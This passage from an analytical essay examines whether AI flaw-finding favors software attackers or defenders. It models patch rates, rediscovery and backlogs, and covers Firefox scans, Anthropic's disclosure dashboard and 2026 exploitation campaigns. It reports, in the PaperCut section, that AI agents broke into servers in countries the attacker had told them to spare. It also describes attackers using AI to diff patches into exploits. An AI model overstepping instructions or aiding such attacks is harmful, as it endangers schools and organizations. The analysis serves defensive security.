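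A filter might also weaken defense, because analysts need to recognize malware and a model has to understand a flaw to repair it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a broad index of AI progress on December 3, so the filter evidently left it strong in general. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions on patching and detecting intruders would be more useful. If those scores fell as much as the hacking score, Moonshot would have made a somewhat weaker security model, with no particular advantage for defenders.

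A company that keeps its model on its own servers can leave the model's ability to attack in place and restrict how people use it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their access programs. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on common ciphers. A specialized service could accept code, find and test flaws in a sealed environment, and return only the repaired program. The customer would never receive the exploits the model built. Attackers could still study the repair to work out the original flaw, and the operator would have to be trustworthy, but a stolen customer account would be much less useful to an attacker.

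## Whether finding more software flaws favors defenders in the end

Attackers and defenders can use the same flaw-finding models, and both will keep getting better ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, expects defenders to win. In its April 2026 announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, it wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Offensive-then-defensive scaling, the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe described in 2019, also favors defenders in the long run, but that advantage may never arrive if too few fixes reach users.

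### When both sides invest more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* starts from a contest success function, a tool economists use to study conflict. The function $F(A, D)$ gives an attacker's expected success when the attacker invests $A$ and the defender invests $D$. Success could be measured in captured territory or number of zero-days, and investment in money or capability.

Earlier scholars often described the balance with a single fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, the ratio is 3 to 1, which implies that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change as the defender invests more. Their "ratio-for-success" is

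$$R(D) = \frac{D}{A_{\min}}$$

where $A_{\min}$ is the smallest investment that lets the attacker expect a chosen level of success. This is the ratio $B$ from land war turned upside down, so a larger $R$ means an easier attack. If $R$ rises at first and falls later as $D$ grows, the contest shows offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A border with ten possible crossing points shows why that can happen. Suppose each point has room for one division on each side, and each defender can stop two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker sends each of its divisions to a different point. If each side has one division, 0.8 of a division breaks through. With two or three divisions each, 1.2 divisions break through. With four, 0.8 does, and with five, nobody gets through, because the defender then has half a division at every point,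 which is enough to stop a full one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, fortifications along part of France's eastern border. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

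### The model for software

In software, the gaps are flaws that the defender has not found. The defender here is everyone with an interest in fixing a system. The number of zero-days an attacker can expect to hold is

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

$N$ is the total number of flaws in the system. $A$ and $D$ are the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured in units that each yield one discovery on average. The first factor is therefore the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender misses.

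The table works this out for a system with 100 flaws. The last two columns concern an attacker who wants just one zero-day.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds | Discoveries needed to expect one zero-day | Attacker's effort as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 11% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 | 101% |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible | |

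With equal effort, the attacker's stock of zero-days peaks when each side has found half the flaws. It shrinks after that, but the defender is still far from safe, because an attacker who needs only one zero-day has a cost advantage until the defender has found almost everything. If each side has found 99 out of 100 flaws, there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed.

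Many programs have several layers of protection, which makes safety easier to reach. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out of it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that this is why real attackers usually have to combine several flaws. Suppose defenders have found 90 of the 100 flaws in each layer, and an attacker finds 10 of the 100 at random. The attacker has about a 67 percent chance of finding a flaw the defenders missed in any one layer, but only about a 30 percent chance of finding one in all three layers of a three-layer program.

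The model represents AI as an increase in $A$ and $D$ together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, explain why they trust such a forecast more than most predictions about weapons. A new kind of weapon leads to new tactics, which armies discover partly by trial and error. The effects of having more of an existing weapon are easier to calculate because less changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expected that defenders would eventually be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a piece of software.

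### Found but not fixed

Not every contest turns in the defender's favor. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the turn will come if four conditions hold:

1. A defender who fully covers a point can stop almost any attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

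Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. Four of every 100 missiles get through. If both sides multiply their arsenals by ten, 40 of 1,000 get through, so the damage grows even though the share stays the same. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

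Software may fail the same condition for a different reason. The formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, even if users never install a fix. A small extension, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's, allows for this. Let $p$ be the chance that a flaw the defender has found is also fixed on a given user's computer. As long as neither side has run out of flaws to find, the number of flaws the attacker can use against that computer is

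$$A\left(1 - \frac{pD}{N}\right)$$

Some of these are no longer zero-days, because the software's maker knows about them, but they work just as well on an unpatched machine. The table again assumes equal effort and 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | All fixed ($p = 1$) | 80% fixed | 50% fixed | 30% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 | 65.7 |
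| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

When both sides find $x$ flaws, the attacker's total of usable flaws peaks at $x = N/(2p)$. If $p$ is one half or less, that point is at or beyond $N$, so the total keeps rising until both sides have found all $N$ flaws. Even if $p$ is 80 percent, the attacker has 20 usable flaws left after both sides have found every flaw.

The eventual advantage for defense that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe therefore depends at least as much on repairing flaws as on finding them. It is too early to estimate $p$ reliably for AI-found flaws, but by May 2026 maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, though much of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained.

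The formula also helps defenders decide what to work on next. Only the product $pD$ matters, so they should usually raise the smaller factor first. If defenders have found 90 of 100 flaws but fixed only half of those, finding the last ten would cut an equally active attacker's total from 49.5 to 45. Raising the share of found flaws that are fixed from 50 to 60 percent would cut it to about 41.

For any fixed $A$, a larger $D$ reduces what the attacker can use, so none of this is a reason for defenders to search less while attackers search more. That conclusion could fail if the defender's own discoveries help the attacker.

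### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it too. If he was right, defenders who find and fix flaws barely reduce the number available to attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study they knew of on how often flaws are rediscovered, a 2017 RAND report, supported Rescorla's claim without settling it.

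Their model matches Rescorla's conclusion when both sides have searched only a little. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 10, they will have an average of 0.01 flaws in common. If each side finds 5,000, the defender will on average have found half of the flaws the attacker found. A low rate of rediscovery in 2005 or 2017 is weak evidence of what happens when machines search thoroughly, because it could mean that people had found only a small share of the flaws.

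This also suggests a way to estimate $N$, similar to how ecologists count fish by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, then

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two teams each find 50 flaws in a system, and 25 of those flaws were found by both, the system probably has about 100 flaws in total. If only one flaw was found by both, the total is probably about 2,500.

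Rediscovery now seems more common. In a post about its rewards for outside researchers, Mozilla said that duplicate reports of security bugs had recently increased. Some researchers were also managing to race its internal tools to new flaws, so Mozilla extended the period it reserves for those tools to seven days. This makes Rescorla's claim look weaker for Firefox than it did for software in general in 2005.

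Duplicates don't prove that Firefox is running out of flaws, though. Two people who give similar instructions to the same AI model may find the same easy flaws while thousands of others remain, which would make the fish-counting estimate much too low. Garfinkel and Dafoe foresaw that automated tools might find more similar flaws than people do. In their analysis, this favors the defender, because more of the flaws the attacker discovers are ones the defender has already found. An attacker could respond by choosing a different AI model or training one to search for flaws that popular models tend to miss.

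Rediscovery matters even more if publishing a fix reveals the flaw. Let $a$ be the chance that an attacker would have found a particular flaw without help, and assume the worst case, in which every attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Before publication, the chance that the attacker can use it against a given computer is $a$. Afterward it is $1 - p$, the chance that the computer lacks the fix. Publishing therefore reduces the danger only if

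$$p + a > 1$$

If attackers would have found 5 percent of such flaws on their own, publishing a fix does more good than harm only if more than 95 percent of computers install it. If attackers would have found half, just over 50 percent is enough.

The deflection dilemma also applies to a single software flaw. Leaving the flaw alone is attractive only if nobody else is likely to find it, just as Sagan could recommend waiting only if others wouldn't build a deflector. AI weakens the case for leaving flaws alone because it makes rediscovery more likely. It also makes fixes easier to reverse-engineer, which moves the situation closer to the worst case.

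The calculation is probably too pessimistic about the long-term effects of publishing. $p$ usually rises as more users install a fix, whereas a flaw that defenders leave alone can stay dangerous for decades. Defenders can also limit what they reveal. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla keeps detailed bug reports private until most users have updated.

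### Is Firefox running out of flaws?

Firefox offers unusually good public evidence because Mozilla has scanned it repeatedly with different models and published many of the results. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks early in 2026, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

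Mozilla credits the jump to both stronger models and better methods, so the comparison doesn't show that Mythos Preview is ten times better at finding flaws. Between the two scans, Mozilla's engineers built a system that ran many searches in parallel, each aimed at one file. It also filtered out duplicates and sent real flaws to the right people. But better methods could not have produced such a jump if Firefox had been close to running out of flaws.

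More Firefox flaws turned up later in the year. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reported 76 at the end of September. Firefox 159 fixed 167 on October 27, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced that its specialized model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unreported flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

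| Date in 2026 | What the number covers | Flaws | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Found by Claude Opus 4.6, fixed in Firefox 148 | 22 | 14 |
| April | Found by Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 180 |
| April | All security fixes in that month's releases | 423 | |
| Late September | Vulnerabilities that Mozilla listed | 76 | |
| October 27 | All published fixes in Firefox 159 | 167 | 108 |
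| November | New flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | 81 |

The rows overlap. April's 423 include the 271, and some of GPT-6 Cyber's 81 may be among the fixes in Firefox 159.

Mozilla also changed how it counts flaws. Software makers give publicly disclosed flaws identification numbers called CVEs. In April, Mozilla grouped 316 internally discovered bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each such bug, so someone who compared only CVE counts might think Firefox had become much less secure. It is unclear which method the September figure follows.

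The October figure is easier to compare with April's count of individual bugs. Mozilla's list of advisories shows that Firefox had a main release every two weeks that autumn, so two releases like Firefox 159 would fix 334 flaws in a month. That is somewhat below April's 423 but more than ten times the 20 to 30 a month that Mozilla fixed through 2025. These numbers don't clearly show that the supply of flaws is shrinking.

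The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found are the strongest evidence that the supply of undiscovered flaws will not run out soon. Mozilla had been scanning Firefox with leading models for about nine months, and a new model still found dozens of serious flaws. Mozilla had already written in May that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

The 81 flaws are still consistent with a finite supply. Mozilla believes the supply is finite because Firefox consists of modules that people can understand, and because by April its engineers had seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They therefore doubt predictions that future models will discover entirely new kinds of vulnerability. If a later model finds more flaws of familiar kinds, that only shows that the supply will take longer to exhaust.

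A clear test would be to run the same model over the same code again after Mozilla has fixed every flaw the first scan found. If the second scan finds far fewer flaws, that model is running out of flaws it can find. Each stronger model raises $N$ again, because $N$ in practice means the number of flaws that somebody can find with the tools available.

Stronger models can also make old flaws more dangerous. GPT-6 Cyber helped show that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). In a test on Linux, the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same research setup, so an attacker who upgraded from Sol to GPT-6 Cyber would have had 5.7 times as many usable exploits. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula does not account for this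 change because it treats every flaw as equally usable from the start.

Mozilla rates many bugs as high severity after seeing the program mishandle memory, usually without building an exploit, so its counts don't show how many bugs could be used to take over a computer. Rating bugs this way is sensible when exploits are getting easier to build, since a bug that looks harmless this year may be exploitable next year.

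One of the best results for defenders came from a change to Firefox's design. Outside researchers had sometimes escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates that its code uses to build objects. Mozilla's engineers locked these templates by default instead of fixing each flaw separately. When they later read the logs of their AI scans, they saw that the models had tried many times to escape this way and had been blocked every time. A change like this removes many points from the attack surface at once, so defenders can approach saturation without finding every flaw.

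Firefox probably shows what a well-staffed project can achieve, since more than 100 people contributed code to the spring repairs. But fixing the flaws in one browser doesn't protect other programs, which attackers can target instead. By May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that they contained 23,019 vulnerabilities, or about 23 per project. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those it had rated high or critical and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were in fact high or critical.

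### When new code adds new flaws

The model assumes that nobody adds flaws during the contest, but programmers change most important software every day. Suppose new code adds $k$ flaws a month, and defenders find and fix a share $f$ of all the flaws present each month. The number of flaws then settles where additions equal removals, at

$$N^{*} = \frac{k}{f}$$

A project that adds 20 flaws a month and removes 10 percent of its existing flaws each month will settle at 200 flaws. If better tools raise the removal rate to 50 percent, the total falls to 40. If programmers then use AI to write five times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the total returns to 200, and the program is no safer even though AI has sped up both writing code and removing flaws.

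Mozilla raises a related worry in a footnote to its April announcement. If AI does more of the programming, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the complexity of bugs may grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. That would undermine Mozilla's argument that the supply of bugs is finite, which depends on code that people can reason about. Mozilla treats this as a future risk to avoid, especially in browsers and operating systems.

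Firefox's totals can't show whether AI-written code adds flaws faster than AI tools remove them, because a count of fixes mixes old flaws with new ones. Some of the flaws found in the spring predated AI programming tools, including one that had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. If maintainers published when each flaw entered the code, outsiders could see whether the number of old flaws was shrinking and whether new code was getting worse.

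Scanning code before release should help defenders more than scanning old code does. In May, Mozilla planned to check each change as programmers submitted it, much as many Glasswing partners check their new code. For flaws caught before release, $p$ doesn't matter and no published fix can reveal them. The defender also gets to search first, an advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out. Memory-safe languages and formal verification help in a similar way by reducing $k$.

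### Advantages on each side

The balance between attackers and defenders depends on more than the number of software flaws found. For *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of CSET collected from the literature nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considered how AI might change each one. He concluded in 2025 that there was no single answer to whether AI would help offense or defense overall.

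The table pairs six of these arguments with evidence from 2026. The pairings are rough because each piece of evidence comes from one browser or one simulated network.

| Argument on Lohn's list | Side it favors | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders shape the ground on which attackers operate | Defense | Stronger: locked templates blocked many AI attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox |
| Attackers have to get through every defense | Defense | Weaker: GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardened network in all 12 runs, though nobody was defending it |
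| Attacks take time | Defense | Weaker: half of those runs took 15.4 hours or less |
| Attackers need only one success | Offense | Still strong: a new model found 81 serious flaws in heavily scanned code |
| Defenders need their systems to stay reliable | Offense | Still strong: every Firefox bug needed careful work to fix properly |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Offense | Weaker at Mozilla, which moved to faster releases in September |

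Two of these arguments, that attackers need only one success and that they have to get through every defense, seem contradictory but can both be true of a layered system. An attacker needs only one flaw to get through a layer, but needs a flaw in every layer to get through the whole system. AI therefore helps defenders most when they use it to add or strengthen layers, and less when they use it only to reduce the number of flaws in one layer.

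Lohn also divides attackers into states, criminals and thrill seekers, and defenders into governments, large companies and small organizations, because AI will affect each group differently. Even the cost of attacking is hard to summarize. In earlier work for RAND, he and his colleagues found cost estimates for offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million.

Assessments from 2026 are more confident than Lohn's, but they differ. Mozilla thinks defenders can now win decisively, and Anthropic expects them to have the advantage eventually. The NCSC's David Chismon stresses that attackers are freer to use AI than defenders are.

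Much of the disagreement probably comes from looking at different defenders. Mozilla's engineers can fix a program they understand and send the update straight to its users, so both $D$ and $p$ can be high for them. The NCSC has to think about every organization in Britain, including those that run software nobody has scanned and those that install fixes slowly. Under the extended formula, the same improvement in flaw-finding could make Firefox safer and leave many of those organizations more exposed.

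## Whether fixes arrive before attackers use them

An attacker who compares a program's code before and after a fix has to study only the few lines that changed, even if the program has a million. The method also works on commercial programs whose source code is secret, because specialists can compare the compiled files. In 2008, computer scientists showed that software could sometimes turn a patch into an exploit automatically.

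Open-source maintainers often reveal a fix before users can install it, because they change the code in public and issue a new release later. In February 2026, a contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) looked up the fixes for several flaws that Anthropic had written about. The maintainers of Ghostscript, a program that processes documents for printing, had kept their bug report private, but the fix was already in the public code. The latest release dated from September 2025 and didn't include it.

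The patch gap matters most when attackers are quick. Count the days from the publication of a fix. If attackers have a working exploit after $t_e$ days and an operator installs the fix after $t_i$ days, the operator's computer is exposed for

$$E = \max(0,\; t_i - t_e)$$

days. An operator who installs every fix within 20 days is safe from attackers who need 30. If AI cuts the attackers' time to half a day, the same operator is exposed for 19.5 days without having become any slower. When attackers find a flaw before its maker does, $t_e$ is negative, and even an operator who installs the fix immediately has been exposed for a while. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to "N-days", flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched.

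### Reports pile up faster than fixes

Someone has to write a fix before anyone can install it. The table tracks the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software, as of May 22, 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
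| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked for the raw findings, so the 530 reports include an estimated 175 flaws that nobody had checked. Anthropic also knew of 827 confirmed flaws at these two levels that it had not yet reported. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Many were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

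Companies fixing their own code patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of a tool called Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also didn't have to send each report to a volunteer and wait.

The next table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the newer ones come from the dashboard's November 2 update (Anthropic, 2026).

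| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

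The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also decline to fix some real bugs, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code, and they fix others without announcing it. The dashboard doesn't track the last stage, when users install the patch, because it counts a patch as soon as the maintainer releases it.

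There is also a backlog of flaws that have yet to be reported. By November, Mythos Preview and other Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but had passed on only 1,862 findings to maintainers. That left up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws waiting, although some were duplicates of flaws that others had already reported. A thief who copied the list would have a large stock of unpatched flaws.

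Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, but when Anthropic publishes the details later, outsiders can check that they match the fingerprint. Outsiders therefore don't have to rely entirely on the company's word about what it has found, though they still can't confirm that the list is complete.

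### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined an earlier version of these records for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability information. Almost five months after Glasswing began, Anthropic listed 26,153 findings. Its detailed ledger marked 202 of them (0.8 percent) as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421 patches. The ledger also contained 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

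The 0.8 percent figure is a harsh measure because the candidates include every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Most had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The mismatch between 202 and 421 is harder to excuse. If 202 was right, maintainers were even further behind than Anthropic said.

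Garrity also found that Claude overrated the severity of flaws. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Maintainers are better placed than a model to judge whether an attacker can reach a piece of code, so operators shouldn't treat every finding as an emergency. But maintainers can also take flaws too lightly, as later became clear with the PHP flaws.

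Eighteen of the flaws already had patches when Anthropic reported them. In an earlier review, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. These earlier fixes saved maintainers some work, but they also show that others, possibly including attackers, can find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

### Attacks before and after the patch

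Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, tracks when attackers begin to exploit a flaw relative to the release of its patch. The average moved from 63 days after the patch in 2018 to one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

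A negative average doesn't mean that patches usually arrive too late. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws a week after their patches and a tenth flaw 133 days before its patch. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times 7 - 133}{10} = -7 \text{ days}$$

yet prompt patching would have stopped the attacks on nine of the ten. Mandiant (2026) also draws the report's figures from its own investigations of targeted attacks, which probably involve more skilled attackers than most organizations face.

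Most of the fall happened before AI agents could do much hacking. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) makes a similar point about the speed of attacks. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, although a kill switch kept it from encrypting most of them.

Rapid7 (2026) instead counted newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation, and found 146 in 2025, up from 71 the year before. These were still a small share of the thousands of serious flaws disclosed that year. An operator who could tell which flaws attackers would choose could patch those first and take more time over the rest.

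In three incidents in 2026, a few quiet attacks came before the fix and many more followed soon after it. The first, described in the field notes of the security site rfxn (2026), involved cPanel, software for managing web servers.

| Target | First known attempts | Fix or disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cPanel | April 11 | About April 28 | A 72-hour surge once someone published an exploit |
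| PaperCut | Before August 27 | August 27 | 440 servers compromised from August 31 to September 2 |
| PHP | October 17 | October 21 | Millions of attempts within a day, but few confirmed break-ins |

#### PaperCut

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On August 27, it issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting (SC Media, 2026). On August 31, according to the security company GreyNoise (2026), an attacker who probably speaks Russian downloaded the versions from before and after the fix, compared them, and used AI to develop exploits. Starting from an empty folder, the attacker broke into a real organization in just under four hours.

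The full campaign began the next morning and reached 11 organizations in 26 seconds. It compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries, and 204 of the servers belonged to schools or other educational bodies. The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 victims, but had not yet tried at many of the others.

Hundreds of AI agents carried out the campaign, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex, a program for directing coding agents. Restricting the strongest American models therefore did not prevent it. The attacker had told the agents to leave 28 countries alone, including South Africa and Brazil, but they broke into nine South African servers and five Brazilian ones.

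Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) analyzes files that the attacker had left exposed on the internet and concludes that AI mainly saved labor, while the exploitation techniques were familiar. That is still a large change for a school, because an attacker who had to work on each victim by hand might not have bothered to attack one.

The campaign started four days after the patch was released and ended within a week of the release. An organization that required its staff to install critical patches within seven days could have met that deadline and still had a server compromised.

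#### PHP

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but the bugs didn't seem exploitable and nobody fixed them. In August 2026, an audit funded by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit two of PHP's old flaws. By comparison, Mozilla's practice of fixing suspicious memory bugs without waiting for an exploit looks wise.

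The PHP Foundation gave the largest web hosts the fixes before publishing them on October 21, but details leaked early. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported an October 17 attempt to exploit the flaws on one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to study attackers. Several more attempts followed in the 12 hours before the release. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Moses as saying that it was unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether the attempts would have worked on a real system.

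Attack attempts multiplied after the release. The network company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes and millions by late that evening (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). Amazon argued that companies should now measure patch deadlines in hours, because attackers move too quickly for the usual 7 or 30 days.

The damage was much smaller than those numbers suggest. By October 22 nobody had tied the traffic to a confirmed break-in, though confirmed cases came later. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. Dream Research, which investigated what seems to be the same campaign, counted 25 servers and thought the attackers were Chinese and had used AI.

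### Why installing a fix is slow

Writing for the NCSC on September 21, Chismon explained why AI speeds up attackers more than the people who install patches. Automated tools do well when they can check their results, and attackers get a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal, because a network that nobody has broken into may be secure or may not have been attacked yet.

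Mistakes also have worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote staff and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders, so somebody has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Martin cites Chismon's remark that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched repair, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

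In the attacker's PaperCut files, Blackpoint Cyber found a list of 291 failed targets, sorted by what had gone wrong, and a program that could retry failures up to 100 times. The agents could use each failure to improve the next attempt, whereas a defender whose agent broke 291 servers while learning to patch them would have caused a disaster.

Chismon's argument is weaker for writing patches than for installing them. A maintainer can check that an input that used to crash the program no longer does, and that the program still passes its other tests, which is why DARPA's contestants could automate patching. But these tests can't cover every customer's combination of old equipment and custom software.

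The decision to test a patch before installing it is a comparison of two risks. Let $b_0$ be the chance that an untested update causes an outage, $b_1$ the chance after a week of testing, and $K_o$ and $K_a$ the costs of an outage and a break-in. Testing first is worthwhile only if the chance $h$ of a break-in during that week satisfies

$$h < \frac{(b_0 - b_1)\,K_o}{K_a}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a patch cuts the chance of a $100,000 outage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and that a break-in would cost $1 million. Testing then saves $1,500 on average, so it is worth the delay only if the chance of a break-in during that time is below 0.15 percent. When attackers took weeks to build an exploit, the risk in the first week was often lower than that. In the PaperCut case, 440 servers were compromised, equal to about 11 percent of the 4,107 addresses on the attacker's longest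 list, so almost any operator on that list should have installed the patch without testing it.

Most patches never lead to a campaign like that one, and an operator who rushes all of them will cause more outages than necessary. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its attack-detection software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. A hospital with two technicians has good reason to be careful when even a company that specializes in security can make that mistake.

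The NCSC advises defenders to judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An agent that summarizes threat reports is a safe place to start. One that updates a single office printer server and can restore the old version is riskier but probably acceptable. Britain is building a system called Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says the problem of making such agents safe enough to act alone is still unsolved.

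### Signs that defenders are keeping up

However, Martin reported that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months before September 2026, and that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. By May, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Epoch AI, which tracks flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the recent rise in disclosures.

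Operators' work doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of patches. If a company puts fifty fixes into one release instead of ten, its customers still install one update. The larger update may break more things, but attackers also have to sort through fifty changes instead of ten to find the useful ones. The work grows faster for organizations that run hundreds of products from different makers.

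The absence of a rise in attacks is less reassuring than it was in September. The PaperCut campaign had already happened by then, the PHP attacks followed in October, and by November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Amazon's decoys also recorded criminals' AI agents at work between October 3 and November 5, according to Moses. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework.

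Central updating has a more encouraging record, although nobody has run a clean test of it. When a web host updates PHP on its own servers, thousands of customers get the fix without doing anything. DreamHost, one such host, said it had updated its entire network. Whittaker thinks giving these companies the patch early probably saved many servers.

He also thinks the defenders were lucky, because the two flaws were hard to exploit. Tsai quotes an explanation that the attack works on a quiet test machine but often fails on a busy server, where other visitors' requests interfere. Early patching and a difficult exploit both helped, and the available figures can't separate their effects. The PaperCut campaign, by contrast, hit only the versions that customers run on their own servers, where each customer has to install the patch.

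Central updating also means that someone who breaks into a company's update system can send malicious code to all its customers, and that a faulty update can disable all their machines at once. Companies can limit accidental damage by updating a small group of machines first and stopping if they fail.

### Systems that nobody can patch

Some software no longer receives fixes. The PHP maintainers released patches for four version lines, from 8.2 to 8.5, but Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. To get the fix, their operators had to upgrade, which can break an old website. Attackers also hit supermarket refrigeration controllers in the autumn of 2026, and Ezra and Zhang (2026) note in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that those controllers no longer receive updates.

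In other cases a maintainer exists but doesn't respond. By November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, or 29 percent. Some of those reports were recent, and a few maintainers may have fixed the flaw without replying, but other projects have probably lost the people who understood them.

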